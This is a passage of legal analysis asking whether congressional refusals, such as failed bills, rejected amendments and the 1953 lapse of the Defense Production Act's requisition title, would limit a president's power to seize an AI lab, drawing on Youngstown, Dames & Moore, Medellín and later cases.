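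Although Morrison has doubts about congressional silence, he agrees that a president needs a source of power. He recalls taking his ice cream on deck during his first summer of naval training. When a senior midshipman challenged him, Morrison said nobody had told him he couldn't, and the midshipman replied that nobody had told him he could. Morrison thinks a president generally needs permission too, except for powers that the Constitution gives him and a few others closely related to them. Morrison would have ruled against Truman without considering what Congress had failed to do.

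The reply answers the warning in *LTV* well. Jackson's test depends on what Congress wants, so the evidence can come from a later Congress than the one that wrote an earlier law. Eichensehr makes a similar point about vetoed bills. They aren't law, but where the Constitution is unclear they can show that Congress has not accepted the president's view of his own powers.

The argument from Congress's refusal works best when the president's defense depends on what Congress did not do. If he says that earlier presidents seized companies in emergencies and Congress never objected, a recorded vote against the power is an objection, whether or not it has the force of law. The vote would also make it harder for him to argue that a vaguely worded statute implies a power of seizure.

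The reply is less convincing against *Chadha*. The House's vote in that case exposed Chadha to deportation, while refusing to grant a power changes nothing if the president never had it. But Clark and Burton did not rule out a presidential power to act in an emergency for which Congress had made no provision. On that view, a president in the zone of twilight may already have some power to act. If one chamber can take that power away by voting down an amendment, it can change the law without the other chamber or the president.

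The reply doesn't overcome the objection that bills fail for many reasons. Unless members meant to withhold the power, a refusal doesn't show that Congress settled the matter. A bill that died in committee can't establish that intent, whichever side has the burden of proof. It shows only that Congress did not grant the power, which was already clear from the lack of a statute. The president is therefore outside the first zone, but the failed bill does not place him in the third.

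If Congress has not expressed its will, the case falls into Jackson's "zone of twilight," where the president could still lose if nothing gives him the power to act. But Congress's silence might also help him. *Implied Presidential and Congressional Powers* reads Jackson as allowing courts to infer a power from that silence when circumstances show that the president needs one.

How much evidence it takes to reach the third zone is uncertain. Eichensehr prefers a spectrum, on which opposition in Congress moves a president toward prohibition by degrees. She accepts that even a vetoed bill may not be enough by itself to amount to a prohibition. Because a vetoed bill has won a majority in both chambers, an amendment that lost in one chamber is weaker evidence, unless something else shows what the other chamber thought.

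### The criticism of Frankfurter's method

Frankfurter went further than the reply requires by treating the 1947 refusal as equal to a written ban. Tribe finds this hard to reconcile with Frankfurter's opinion for the Court in *Helvering v. Hallock* (1940), where he wrote that judges "walk on quicksand" when they look for a controlling principle in the absence of legislation. Jackson is open to a similar criticism. In 1953, a year after endorsing Frankfurter's account of the Taft-Hartley Act, he said the Court should analyze statutes rather than attempt a "psychoanalysis of Congress".

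The charge against Frankfurter is a little unfair. *Hallock* concerned Congress's failure to correct the Court's own reading of a statute, whereas in 1947 members of Congress had debated the power at issue. Tribe acknowledges that an explicit rejection is closer to speech than ordinary inaction is, but he thinks it leaves the same gap in the law as if nobody had proposed anything. He also suspects judges of using the supposed will of Congress to avoid responsibility for their own decisions. Members of Congress can then hold the courts responsible, so neither branch has to defend the result.

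Textualists, who hold that only the enacted words of a statute are law, object on similar grounds. *Laurence Tribe on Steel Seizure's Missing Dimensions* (2016) compares Tribe's complaint with the law professor John Manning's case for textualism. Tribe and Manning both argue that judges bypass the constitutional procedure for making law when they give effect to intentions that Congress never enacted.

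This objection is stronger now than it was in 1952. Frankfurter approved of judges consulting committee reports and floor debates, though he warned against misuse. Courts later turned away from the practice, according to SCOTUSblog. In 2023, four of the nine justices declined to join the part of an otherwise unanimous opinion that relied on legislative history. When the Court decided *Learning Resources*, the challenge to President Trump's tariffs, Balls & Strikes credited only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing alone, with showing what legislative history could add. A lawyer who relied mainly on the debates around a failed AI bill would face skeptical judges.

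Tribe offers a way to reach Frankfurter's result without asking what Congress wanted. He builds on Douglas's argument that a seizure needs the consent of Congress, since only Congress can raise the money to pay for it. On this view the ranking of refusals hardly matters, because silence blocks a seizure as surely as a vote against granting the power. One objection is that the owner could sue for compensation afterwards, but Tribe replies that Congress would then owe money it had never agreed to spend. The theory would apply to an AI lab as well as a steel mill, but Douglas was the only justice who argued for it in 1952.

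Tribe does accept that a court may consider language Congress rejected before or while it passed a law, because the rejection is part of the context in which Congress chose its words. He objects to using what a later Congress declined to do. Morrison treats proposals rejected in the course of making a law as a separate question, since there is at least an enacted text to interpret. The critics' objections would therefore apply to a bill that failed by itself, but not to the 1947 evidence, because the House voted down the seizure amendment while it was writing the labor bill.

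Even then, context may prove less than Frankfurter wanted. In *Murdock v. Memphis* (1875), which Tribe discusses, Congress had re-enacted a law on appeals from state courts but left out a sentence that had barred the Supreme Court from reviewing rulings based on state law. The Court accepted that the sentence was no longer law but would not infer that Congress had enacted the opposite rule, which it said would have required "plain, unmistakable language". By the same reasoning, the rejected amendment shows that the Taft-Hartley Act did not authorize seizure, but does not by itself show that the act forbade it.

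This criticism applies less to Jackson's own reasons for placing the seizure in the third zone, because he relied mainly on enacted statutes. Eichensehr compares his reasoning to the interpretive rule that a law listing some methods excludes others. A textualist could accept that inference, because the statutes listing the methods had passed both chambers and gone to the president.

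## How later courts have treated refusals by Congress

When presidents have lost leading Supreme Court cases since 1952, they have lost because of something Congress or the Senate had formally adopted, such as a statute or a treaty. Lower courts have sometimes given weight to failed bills. The hardest precedent for the argument that Congress's refusal bars a takeover of an AI company is a 1981 case that the president won even though no statute specifically authorized part of what he had done.

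### Dames & Moore and the Iranian claims

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held its staff hostage. President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president control dealings in foreign-owned property after declaring a national emergency. American companies that Iran owed money sued. One of them, Dames & Moore, claimed about $3.4 million for site studies for a nuclear power plant. A court attached the property of Iranian banks, reserving it to pay any judgment.

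Iran released the hostages in January 1981 under an agreement to end these lawsuits and send the claims to an international tribunal. Carter cancelled the attachments and ordered banks to hand over the frozen assets. His successor, Ronald Reagan, suspended the claims. Dames & Moore sued to stop the government from enforcing these orders.

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the orders for two different reasons. IEEPA expressly lets a president nullify rights in foreign property and compel its transfer, so Carter's orders doing those things belonged in the first zone. But no statute specifically let a president suspend the claims. IEEPA didn't cover them, because a lawsuit over a debt is not a dealing in Iranian property. The government also cited the Hostage Act of 1868, which requires presidents to use means short of war to free citizens wrongly imprisoned by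 a foreign government. The Court doubted that the act applied, because Congress had written it for a different kind of dispute.

Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk when the Court decided the steel case, wrote the opinion. He said that Congress "cannot anticipate and legislate with regard to every possible action" a president might need to take, and that its failure to delegate a power does not imply disapproval, "especially . . . in the areas of foreign policy and national security".

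He then looked for signs that Congress had accepted what Reagan did. The two statutes did not authorize the suspension, but both showed that Congress was willing to give presidents wide discretion in such a crisis. Presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments without asking the Senate, including at least ten times since 1952. In 1949 Congress had set up a commission to distribute the money from these settlements, and it had amended that law several times for particular settlements. It had held hearings on the Iranian agreement but had not passed a law or resolution against it.

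In this case, a refusal by Congress helped the president. Dames & Moore argued that a 1976 law on lawsuits against foreign states had taken away his power to settle claims by executive agreement. Rehnquist replied that the same Congress had considered and rejected several proposals to limit such agreements, so he thought it unlikely that Congress had silently imposed that limit in the 1976 law.

The Court gave less weight to an omission that Dames & Moore pointed out. An older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, had let presidents take title to foreign-owned assets, and Congress had left that power out of IEEPA. The Court agreed that IEEPA gives no power to take title, but it found that the law's wording still covered a forced transfer and that the omission did not narrow the other powers.

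A president who took over an AI lab would cite this case, because Congress could hardly have anticipated modern AI in any detail and Rehnquist's sentence covers national security as well as foreign policy. But he was speaking of cases with "no contrary indication of legislative intent" and a history of Congress going along with similar conduct.

The seizure of a domestic company fails the second condition, a history of congressional acquiescence. Frankfurter found only three comparable seizures before 1952, all from 1941, and the Court then ruled against Truman's. The argument from refusal is easier to make under the first condition than elsewhere. To use *Dames & Moore* against the president, the lab would not have to show that Congress had forbidden the takeover, only that there was some contrary indication of its intent. Good evidence that Congress had deliberately withheld the power could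 be enough. The president could then no longer rely on Rehnquist's reasoning, even if a judge thought the evidence too weak to put the takeover in the third zone.

Rehnquist also applied Jackson's three categories less rigidly. He called them useful but said that any particular action falls somewhere on a spectrum between express authorization and express prohibition. On that view, even a weak refusal by Congress counts somewhat against the president. The Court stressed several times that its decision was narrow. It was working quickly because the government had warned that Iran could treat the United States as in breach if the government did not act by 19 July.

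### Medellín and an implied prohibition

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a president in the third zone even though Congress had not expressly banned his action. José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his conviction and those of other Mexicans, because the authorities had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum directing state courts to comply, even where their own rules would have barred a new hearing.

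The United States had promised by treaty to comply with the international court's judgments. But the Supreme Court held that the treaties were "non-self-executing", meaning they bind the country internationally but do not become law in American courts until Congress passes a statute, which it had not done. The administration argued that the treaties implicitly authorized Bush to carry them out, which would have put him in the first zone, and that Congress had in any case acquiesced.

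Chief Justice John Roberts put the memorandum in the third zone. The Senate approves a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that it will have no domestic effect of its own. Roberts wrote that a president who gives it that effect himself "acts in conflict with the implicit understanding of the ratifying Senate". The argument that Congress had acquiesced failed because acquiescence matters only in the zone of twilight. Roberts added that Congress had not acquiesced in any case, since none of the earlier disputes the government cited had involved turning an international obligation into domestic law.

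This is the best Supreme Court support for the premise that a refusal can express the will of Congress. Although no statute barred Bush from issuing the memorandum, the Court inferred the prohibition from what the Senate had withheld when it approved the treaties.

But the Senate's action in *Medellín* was more formal than voting down an amendment. The Constitution gives the Senate alone the job of consenting to treaties, by a two-thirds vote, so its understanding of a treaty could count without the House. That avoids the objection from *Chadha* that one chamber cannot change the law by itself. The Constitution gives no similar role to one chamber's vote against letting presidents seize companies.

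Roberts limited his classification to Bush's authority "insofar as it is based on" the treaties. He separately considered the claim that presidents have their own power to settle disputes with foreign countries, and rejected it because nobody could name an earlier case in which a president had given such an order to state courts. A president defending the takeover of an AI lab would probably claim several sources of authority. Congress's refusal might defeat one of them and leave the court to consider the rest.

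### Hamdan and limits on a wartime power

In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the government claimed before the U.S. Supreme Court a power closer to the core of a president's military role than seizing a company would be. Militia forces in Afghanistan captured Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni, in 2001 and turned him over to the U.S. military, which took him to Guantánamo Bay. The Bush administration planned to try him before a military commission.

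Congress had already legislated on these commissions in the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which let presidents use them only if the commissions followed the law of war and the applicable parts of the code. The Court found that the procedures for Hamdan's trial did not meet those conditions.

In footnote 23 of *Hamdan*, the Court said that whether or not the president, as commander in chief, may set up commissions when Congress is silent, he "may not disregard limitations" that Congress has imposed in a proper exercise of its own war powers (Opinio Juris, *Case of the Month Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, 2006). The footnote cites the page of Jackson's opinion that describes the third zone, though it does not mention the zones by name.

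The footnote applies Jackson's reasoning about the Selective Service Act to a president's treatment of a foreign prisoner in wartime. If limits set by Congress bind a president there, they presumably also bind him when he takes over a company at home. Under the footnote, a court also does not have to decide what a president could do in an emergency if Congress had said nothing, the question Frankfurter left open.

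*Hamdan* has a narrower use in the argument about refusal, because Congress in that case had granted a power and attached conditions. A lab's lawyers could rely on it directly if a statute now in force allowed the government to take companies only on certain terms. If they had only a failed bill, *Hamdan* would not help them much, because the footnote is about limits that Congress has actually placed on the president.

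### Zivotofsky and winning in the third zone

In *Zivotofsky*, the passport case, Congress had expressly stated its wishes in a 2002 statute, so no one had to infer them. The executive won in the third zone solely because the president has exclusive power to recognize foreign states.

The Court did not accept the executive's wider claim to exclusive control over diplomatic relations. It upheld one specific power and said that presidents remain subject to Congress in foreign affairs generally. A president who had seized an AI lab would therefore gain little in the third zone by showing that the lab's models matter to relations with China. He would have to show that Congress has no say over the seizure itself. Frankfurter's list of seizure statutes is strong evidence against that, since it shows that Congress legislated on the subject from 1916 onward.

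### Failed bills and the sanctuary cities

The clearest modern case in which a court used failed bills against a president is *City & County of San Francisco v. Donald Trump* (2018), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Five days after taking office in 2017, President Trump had ordered officials to make "sanctuary jurisdictions" ineligible for federal grants. These were cities and counties that refused to comply with a law on sharing information about people's immigration status. San Francisco received about $1.2 billion of its $9.6 billion annual budget from the federal government, and Santa Clara County got about 35% of its revenue from federal and federally dependent funds.

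Congress had not made the grants depend on compliance with that law. In a footnote, the court listed 11 bills from 2015 and 2016 aimed at sanctuary cities, none of which had become law. It wrote that Congress had "frequently considered and thus far rejected" legislation to do what the order did. It held that Trump's power was at its "lowest ebb" and ruled 2–1 for the two local governments. It also set aside the nationwide injunction against the order because the trial judge had not made findings to justify one that broad. Judge Ferdinand Fernandez, in dissent, thought the case had come too early and the trial judge had not read the order fairly.

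The Ninth Circuit put Trump's action in the third zone, where a president's power is at its lowest ebb, because Congress has the exclusive power to spend and had not delegated the authority he needed. Jackson would normally have put a mere lack of authorization in the zone of twilight, but the court thought that a president has no share in the power to spend. A 1974 law that limits a president's power to withhold money also counted against Trump.

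The court discussed the failed bills only after it had chosen the zone, so they supported the result but did not determine it. The court did not say in the footnote whether any of the bills got out of committee. The words "thus far" also suggest that Congress was still debating the subject and had not settled on a view.

But the court drew a more modest conclusion from the bills than Frankfurter drew from the 1947 vote. It said that the amount of failed legislation showed how important and divisive the policy was, and that the Constitution requires Congress to work through such questions step by step. On this reasoning, the bills show that Congress is dealing with the subject, and a president who acts alone cuts its debate short. Nobody has to prove that members opposed the power. That could help an AI lab, since members of Congress may write bills about AI for years without agreeing on anything.

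The lab would still have to show that only Congress can authorize the seizure of a company. The Constitution expressly gives Congress alone control over spending, but it has no similar clause about seizing companies. Black and Douglas thought that only Congress could authorize a seizure. A judge who agreed with them would not need the failed bills, but one who thought that presidents have some emergency power over property would need better evidence than the Ninth Circuit had.

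### The border wall and a refused appropriation

In the dispute over the border wall, Congress had refused Trump the $5.7 billion he requested for barriers on the Mexican border. In 2018 members introduced seven bills to authorize or fund more construction, some offering as much as $25 billion, but none passed. In December the House approved the $5.7 billion, but the Senate did not agree. Parts of the government shut down for 35 days. In February 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion, only for fencing in the Rio Grande Valley.

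Trump signed that law and declared a national emergency the same day. The White House named three other sources of money: about $601 million from a Treasury fund, up to $2.5 billion from the Defense Department's budget and up to $3.6 billion from military construction. These totaled about $6.7 billion, well over the $4.3 billion Congress had declined to give him. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and the House failed to override him.

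The first major appeal concerned the $2.5 billion for the border wall. The Defense Department relied on section 8005 of its appropriations act, which let it move money between programs to meet unforeseen military needs, but never for an item that "has been denied by the Congress". In the Ninth Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Trump* (2019), two of the three judges refused to let the transfers go ahead during the appeal. They thought Trump had been asking for the wall for too long to call the need unforeseen, and that Congress had denied the item. Without section 8005, the spending violated the Constitution's rule that no money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation.

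The administration read the word "item" narrowly, arguing that Congress had refused the Department of Homeland Security a large sum for a wall but had never considered the specific stretches of fence that the Defense Department wanted to fund. The Ninth Circuit instead looked at the purpose of the request and treated the fences as part of the wall that Congress had declined to fund. A president accused of defying Congress by seizing an AI lab could similarly argue that Congress had refused a different power over a different sort of company.

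The refusal was powerful evidence in this case because section 8005, which was already in force, barred the transfer once Congress had refused it. Congress had included similar wording in defense appropriations since 1974. The judges therefore did not have to decide what a failed bill means by itself. No similar rule applies to the seizure of a company unless a statute bars a president from taking what Congress has declined to let him take.

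Three weeks after the ruling, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the transfers continue, according to National Review. The majority said that the challengers probably had no right to sue over compliance with section 8005. In June 2020, a different Ninth Circuit panel again found the transfers unlawful, with one judge dissenting, in *Sierra Club v. Donald Trump* (2020). That October, the Ninth Circuit held in *Sierra Club v. Trump* (2020) that the law on military construction did not authorize 11 wall projects either. President Joe Biden stopped the building in January 2021. That July, the Supreme Court vacated the June 2020 judgment, so it no longer has force as a precedent.

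The owner of an AI lab would find it easier to sue than the Sierra Club, an environmental group that objected to how the government spent its own money. The steel companies could sue because the government had taken possession of their mills. But the border wall cases show that a president can do a lot before the courts finish. The administration kept building with the disputed money while the appeals continued. Similarly, an official who gets hold of a lab's model weights for even a few days can copy them.

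### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

Congress had repeatedly given presidents temporary authority to reorganize government agencies, but the last grant lapsed at the end of 1984. In February 2025 Trump ordered agencies to plan large cuts to their workforces. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2025), Judge Susan Illston blocked agencies from carrying out the order. She pointed out that earlier presidents had asked Congress for this kind of authority, and that Trump had sought it without success in his first term.

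In July 2025 the Supreme Court suspended her injunction. It thought the government would probably succeed in showing that the order was lawful, but took no position on the cuts planned at any particular agency. The administration had argued that the order only told agencies to use powers they had under existing law. The justices did not discuss the lapse, so their decision gives little guidance on what a lapse proves. But it shows how a president can get around a lapse by claiming to use other powers that Congress left in place.

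In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the most important recent ruling on a president's emergency economic powers, the U.S. Supreme Court did not place President Trump's tariffs in any of Jackson's zones. The government conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime and relied entirely on IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" imports. Six justices held that this did not include tariffs, which left the government with no other authority to support them.

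The Court did draw a conclusion from what Congress had left out. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, and imposing tariffs or duties is not among them. Other statutes grant tariff powers explicitly and usually limit the rate or duration. The Court reasoned that Congress would have been explicit in IEEPA too if it had wanted to grant such a power there. Like Black's use of the 1947 refusal, this reasoning rebuts the claim that a statute granted the power. It does not show that Congress considered tariffs in 1977 and refused to allow them.

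The ruling makes *Dames & Moore* less useful to a president. The government had cited that case to defend the tariffs, but the Court called it "exceedingly narrow", citing the warnings in Rehnquist's opinion. Roberts also wrote that an emergency is no reason to read a vague statute broadly, and that the link between tariffs and foreign affairs did not change this. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

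Little of this would affect a president who did not rely on a statute. If he defended the takeover of an AI lab as an exercise of his own constitutional power, he would not be conceding that he needed a statute, as the government did in *Learning Resources*, which left it with only IEEPA. The court would then have to decide which of Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* categories applied.

### Which refusals were enough

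Courts can usually rule against a president without relying on a failed bill, and they mostly did so in these cases. In *Hamdan* and *Medellín*, Congress or the Senate had set the terms of the president's authority by a formal act. The Ninth Circuit could rely on the spending power in one dispute and section 8005 in the other. In 1952, Jackson had likewise put three statutory policies ahead of the history of the rejected amendment.

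A lab's lawyers would therefore do best to cite a refusal together with a law on the same subject. If they argue only that Congress declined to let presidents seize companies, the government can reply that bills fail for many reasons. A better argument is that Congress passed a law allowing the government to obtain what it needs from companies, and declined to add seizure to the methods in that law. A judge who distrusts failed bills as evidence could then accept the point about the law and ignore the refusal.

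However, the Supreme Court did not reject the weaker argument outright in any of these decisions. Rehnquist thought it relevant that Congress had not "even passed a resolution" against the Iranian agreement, which suggests that a resolution without legal force could have counted against the president. If members of Congress objected immediately after a takeover, they would weaken any claim that they had acquiesced, even if the president vetoed their bill. If they did nothing for months, the president's lawyers would compare the case to *Dames & Moore*. Congress's silence did not help Truman in 1952, but the Court ruled less than eight weeks after he took the mills.

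### Domestic property and foreign claims

No court has held that a president has less power over domestic property than over foreign claims. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court ruled against an American company, which lost its attachments and had to take its claim to a tribunal abroad. The Court allowed this because the company's claim was against a foreign government with which the president was negotiating. In *Medellín*, Roberts wrote that the claims-settlement cases covered a "narrow set of circumstances", namely agreements to settle civil claims between Americans and foreign governments or citizens. He noted that the practice went back more than 200 years.

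The steel mills had no such connection to a foreign government, and neither would most AI labs. The settlement also gave Dames & Moore another forum in which to pursue its money, which the Court said strengthened the president's case. A seizure gives a company's owners less than that. The Court did not decide whether suspending the claims was a taking that required compensation, but it held that the company could sue the government for payment if it was. An AI lab could probably bring a similar suit after a seizure, but a right to payment would not establish that the president had the authority to take the property.

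The distinction would be harder to apply if a president took control of an AI lab to carry out an agreement with another country, such as one limiting the training of powerful models. His lawyers could argue that the takeover was part of settling a major foreign dispute, as the suspension of claims had been. But under *Medellín* a president cannot turn an international promise into domestic law by himself, and the long practice that led the Court to uphold Reagan's order involved settling claims, not running companies.

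## The requisition power that lapsed in 1953

In September 1950, with American troops in Korea, Congress passed the Defense Production Act, which gave presidents a general power to take private property for national defense. Congress let that power end in 1953 but kept much of the rest of the act, which presidents still use. A lab's lawyers would want a refusal like this one, because it comes with a law on the same subject.

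The original act had seven titles. Three are still active, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee. Title I covers priority orders, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production, and Title VII holds definitions and general powers. The other four let presidents requisition property (Title II), cap prices and wages (IV), settle labor disputes (V) and control credit (VI).

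### What Title II allowed

Section 201 let the president requisition equipment, supplies and component parts, along with the materials and facilities needed to make, service or operate them. He first had to make three findings:

1. The national defense needed the use of the property.
2. The need was immediate and would not wait, and no other source of supply could meet it.
3. The government had exhausted all other means of getting the property on fair and reasonable terms.

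The government had to pay just compensation, and the president set the amount. An owner who thought it too low received part of the money at once and could sue for the rest. When the government no longer needed the property, the former owner could generally buy it back at fair value.

In 1951 Congress split this power in two. Requisition was now mainly for equipment and other movable goods. For land and factories, a new subsection, 201(b), let the president go to court to condemn the property or just its temporary use. The main difference was speed. The government could requisition goods by order and argue about the price afterwards, but it normally had to try to negotiate a purchase before starting condemnation proceedings.

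A steel mill fell under the slower procedure, section 201(b), which Truman's lawyers told the Supreme Court was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. They were objecting to terms Congress had set only about eight months before the seizure.

Title II would have clearly covered only part of an AI lab. The government could have requisitioned the lab's chips and servers as equipment and condemned its offices and data centers. Model weights are less clearly covered, because the section listed physical things and weights are information, though a court might have stretched "supplies" or "materials" to include them. The title also gave the government no direct way to take charge of a company, as Sawyer did with the mills. Officials could have condemned the temporary use of a building and put their own managers inside, but the staff would have been free to leave. The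 lapsed power was therefore narrower than the one a president would need to take over an AI lab and keep it working, so its lapse is weaker evidence about that larger power.

### How it ended

Congress had considered seizure the year before it let Title II lapse. On 10 June 1952, eight days after losing in the Supreme Court, Truman asked Congress for a law that would let him seize the steel mills. Congress did not pass one, and asked him to use the Taft-Hartley procedure instead. That month it also renewed Title II for another year. Members were evidently still willing to let the president take property that the armed forces needed, but not to let him seize an industry to stop a strike.

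In his State of the Union address of February 1953, the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, said he would let wage and price controls end. He also wanted to drop controls on materials, except for defense priorities and scarce items essential to defense. Congress largely followed that plan at the next renewal. The amending law extended Titles I, III and VII for two years. Its termination clause ended Titles IV and V on 30 April 1953 and Titles II and VI on 30 June.

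The timing suggests that Congress simply let the requisition title lapse along with other wartime controls, rather than choosing to end requisition in particular. The title expired on the same day as the credit controls and two months after the price ceilings, as part of a program for returning the economy to normal. Levin describes the lapsed powers as a group and does not single out requisition. The dates and the text of the law don't show why Congress acted, so to show a deliberate choice, a lab's lawyers would need a committee report or a speech from 1953 as explicit as Robert Taft's in 1947.

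Congress let the power lapse deliberately, whereas the FBI lost its business-records power in 2020 by accident. In 1953 Congress went through the act title by title, deciding what to keep, and passed a law recording the result. Peace cannot fully explain the lapse, because requisition ended before the Korean armistice of 27 July, while the fighting was still going on, although by then many people expected it to stop soon.

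### More than fifty renewals

Most of the surviving act expires unless Congress renews it, and Levin counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950. Congress used some of them to change the act substantially, but it did not bring back requisition. The changes widened the definition of national defense, made energy a strategic and critical material for Title I, and let businesses in certain allied countries receive Title III money.

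Congress did not restore the requisition power during the Covid-19 pandemic, an obvious occasion to do so. The first Trump administration used Title I of the Defense Production Act for a $489.4 million contract under which General Motors was to build 30,000 ventilators. In 2021 Congress provided $10 billion to buy medical supplies under the act's three active titles.

But not every one of the 53 renewals was a decision about seizure. Levin points out that some changed little or nothing and served mainly to move the expiry date. A member who voted for one of those had no particular reason to think about a requisition title that had lapsed decades earlier. If nobody proposed restoring it, these votes are close to congressional silence on seizure, however many there were.

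The act's recent history also shows that Congress can let a power lapse without meaning to refuse it. The act's main powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and Congress later authorized them retroactively for that period. They lapsed again in October and November 2025. According to Holland & Knight's *Defense Situation Report* (2025), the November funding law then moved the expiry date from 30 September 2025 to 30 January 2026. The 2025 lapse happened because Congress missed a deadline, not because it had decided to stop presidents from placing priority orders.

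Unlike these, Title II's lapse was selective, since Congress renewed the neighboring titles in the same law, and it has lasted more than 73 years. A court could reasonably infer that Congress was content to do without the power. That inference leaves open whether Congress also wanted to stop presidents from claiming the power on their own authority.

The Defense Production Act's current expiry date is 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding law's text, moved the date from 30 September and changed nothing else in the act. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August and the House by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and that it became law the next day. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists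 the act among the laws the stopgap extended.

### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until 30 September 2031 and renumber its titles. In the text that came out of committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title II, formerly the requisition title, covers expanding productive capacity and supply, which is now Title III. None of the four titles in the new table of contents is for requisition.

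The bill would mostly tighten the limits on the president. He can now use Title I when he thinks it "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The bill would delete "or appropriate". It would also let him use the priority and allocation powers only to address a national emergency he has declared, a natural disaster he has declared under the federal disaster relief law, or a public health emergency. He could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for at most a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

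The first condition is mild, because the president declares the national emergency himself. But he would have to do so publicly and before using the power.

H.R. 7688's limits on buying shares are more relevant to a takeover. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which would make the department its largest shareholder. The company cited section 303 of the act as the legal basis. That section allows purchases and subsidies but does not explicitly mention equity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). H.R. 7688 would bar the government from buying shares under section 303 if the purchase left it holding 15 percent or more of a company. Before buying any shares, officials would have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on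 reasonable terms. They would also have to try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible.

If Congress enacted these limits, an AI lab could argue that Congress would hardly have barred the government from buying 15 percent of a company with its consent while leaving the president free to seize the whole company without it. The president's lawyers would answer, correctly, that the cap's wording covers only purchases under that section. But the lab would be relying on an enacted condition, which courts have treated as much better evidence than a failed bill.

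H.R. 7688 would also weaken the objection that nobody had AI in mind. It would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee of agency heads that oversees the act, and it lists artificial intelligence first among the fields the subcommittee would consider. If the bill passed, Congress would have revised its main law on industry and defense with AI in mind and still not included a requisition power.

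It is still only a bill. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 4 March. The committee formally reported it on 15 April. The Congressional Research Service noted in mid-August that no companion bill had appeared in the Senate.

Its sponsor, Warren Davidson, also tried to attach it to the annual defense bill in June by filing the text as an amendment, published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of amendments to the bill, shows that the House adopted by voice vote French Hill's amendment to reauthorize the Defense Production Act. The list's summary of Hill's amendment covers financial support and the allocation of resources, but not the taking of property.

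The unanimous committee vote is therefore little evidence, for now, of where Congress stands on seizure. The members voted to renew and tighten existing powers, and they could support a bill that omits requisition without opposing requisition itself. If Congress defeated a proposal to restore the old Title II, that would be much closer to what happened in 1947.

### How strong the inference is

The best case for treating the lapse as a refusal starts with its timing. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, only a year after the Supreme Court ruled in the steel case. Before that ruling, a member could vote against a seizure power because he thought the president already had it, as several did in 1941. By 1953 that belief was much harder to hold, so members who let the main requisition statute end had good reason to expect that future presidents would lack the power.

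The lapse still looks like weaker evidence than the 1947 vote. It shares two of the five features that made the 1947 evidence persuasive, because the power was specific and Congress kept other methods for getting what it needed from industry. The events were recent too, but there was no vote on requisition itself. Title II is also a poor match for the takeover of an AI company, since it was for obtaining property that the military needed to use, at a time when no company's main asset was a computer file.

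How much the mismatch matters depends on how broadly a court describes the power Congress withheld. If it was the power "to take private property for defense without the owner's consent", that covers a data center as well as a machine-tool plant, even though nobody in 1953 could have imagined a data center. Statutes routinely apply to things invented after they were passed. But that principle applies to words Congress enacted, and it is harder to say that by not renewing a power, Congress decided anything about facts no member knew of.

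The lapse is probably good evidence that presidents no longer have a general statutory power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act. It would also make it hard for a president to argue that Title I implies such a power. Without support from other laws, though, the lapse is weak evidence that Congress meant to forbid a takeover.

### The trouble with relying on Jackson

The lapse is also a problem for the argument it is supposed to support. Jackson relied on three statutory policies to put the steel seizure in the third zone, and the condemnation power in Title II was one of them. He wrote that Truman could not claim that his own method was "necessitated or invited by failure of Congress to legislate" on the subject. Without Title II, a later president comes closer to being able to make that claim, because he could argue that the act once had rules for taking a factory for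 defense and now has none.

A critic could add that the evidence seems to count against the president whatever Congress does. The existence of Title II, which granted a power with conditions, counted against him in 1952, and in the argument about AI labs its lapse counts against him as well.

A conditional grant allows the president to take property only on certain terms. If Congress then deliberately ends the grant, it limits him further, because he may no longer take property even on those terms. It would be strange if a president who needed three findings and a payment to requisition machine tools on 30 June 1953 could have taken them the next day with no findings.

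This result would be less strange than it sounds. Moving a case into the zone of twilight only leaves the president with whatever power the Constitution gives him, which may be none. Courts have also accepted this kind of result before. In the *Flying Fish* case, Marshall thought a president might have had more power without a statute than with one. Congress closed a similar gap in 1971 by banning detention without a statute as well as repealing the emergency detention law, but it added no such ban when the requisition power lapsed in 1953.

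The lapse of Title II would have mattered most to Justice Tom Clark, who let the gravity of a crisis determine the president's power only where Congress had laid down no procedure. Under his approach, that exception covers more cases each time a procedure expires.

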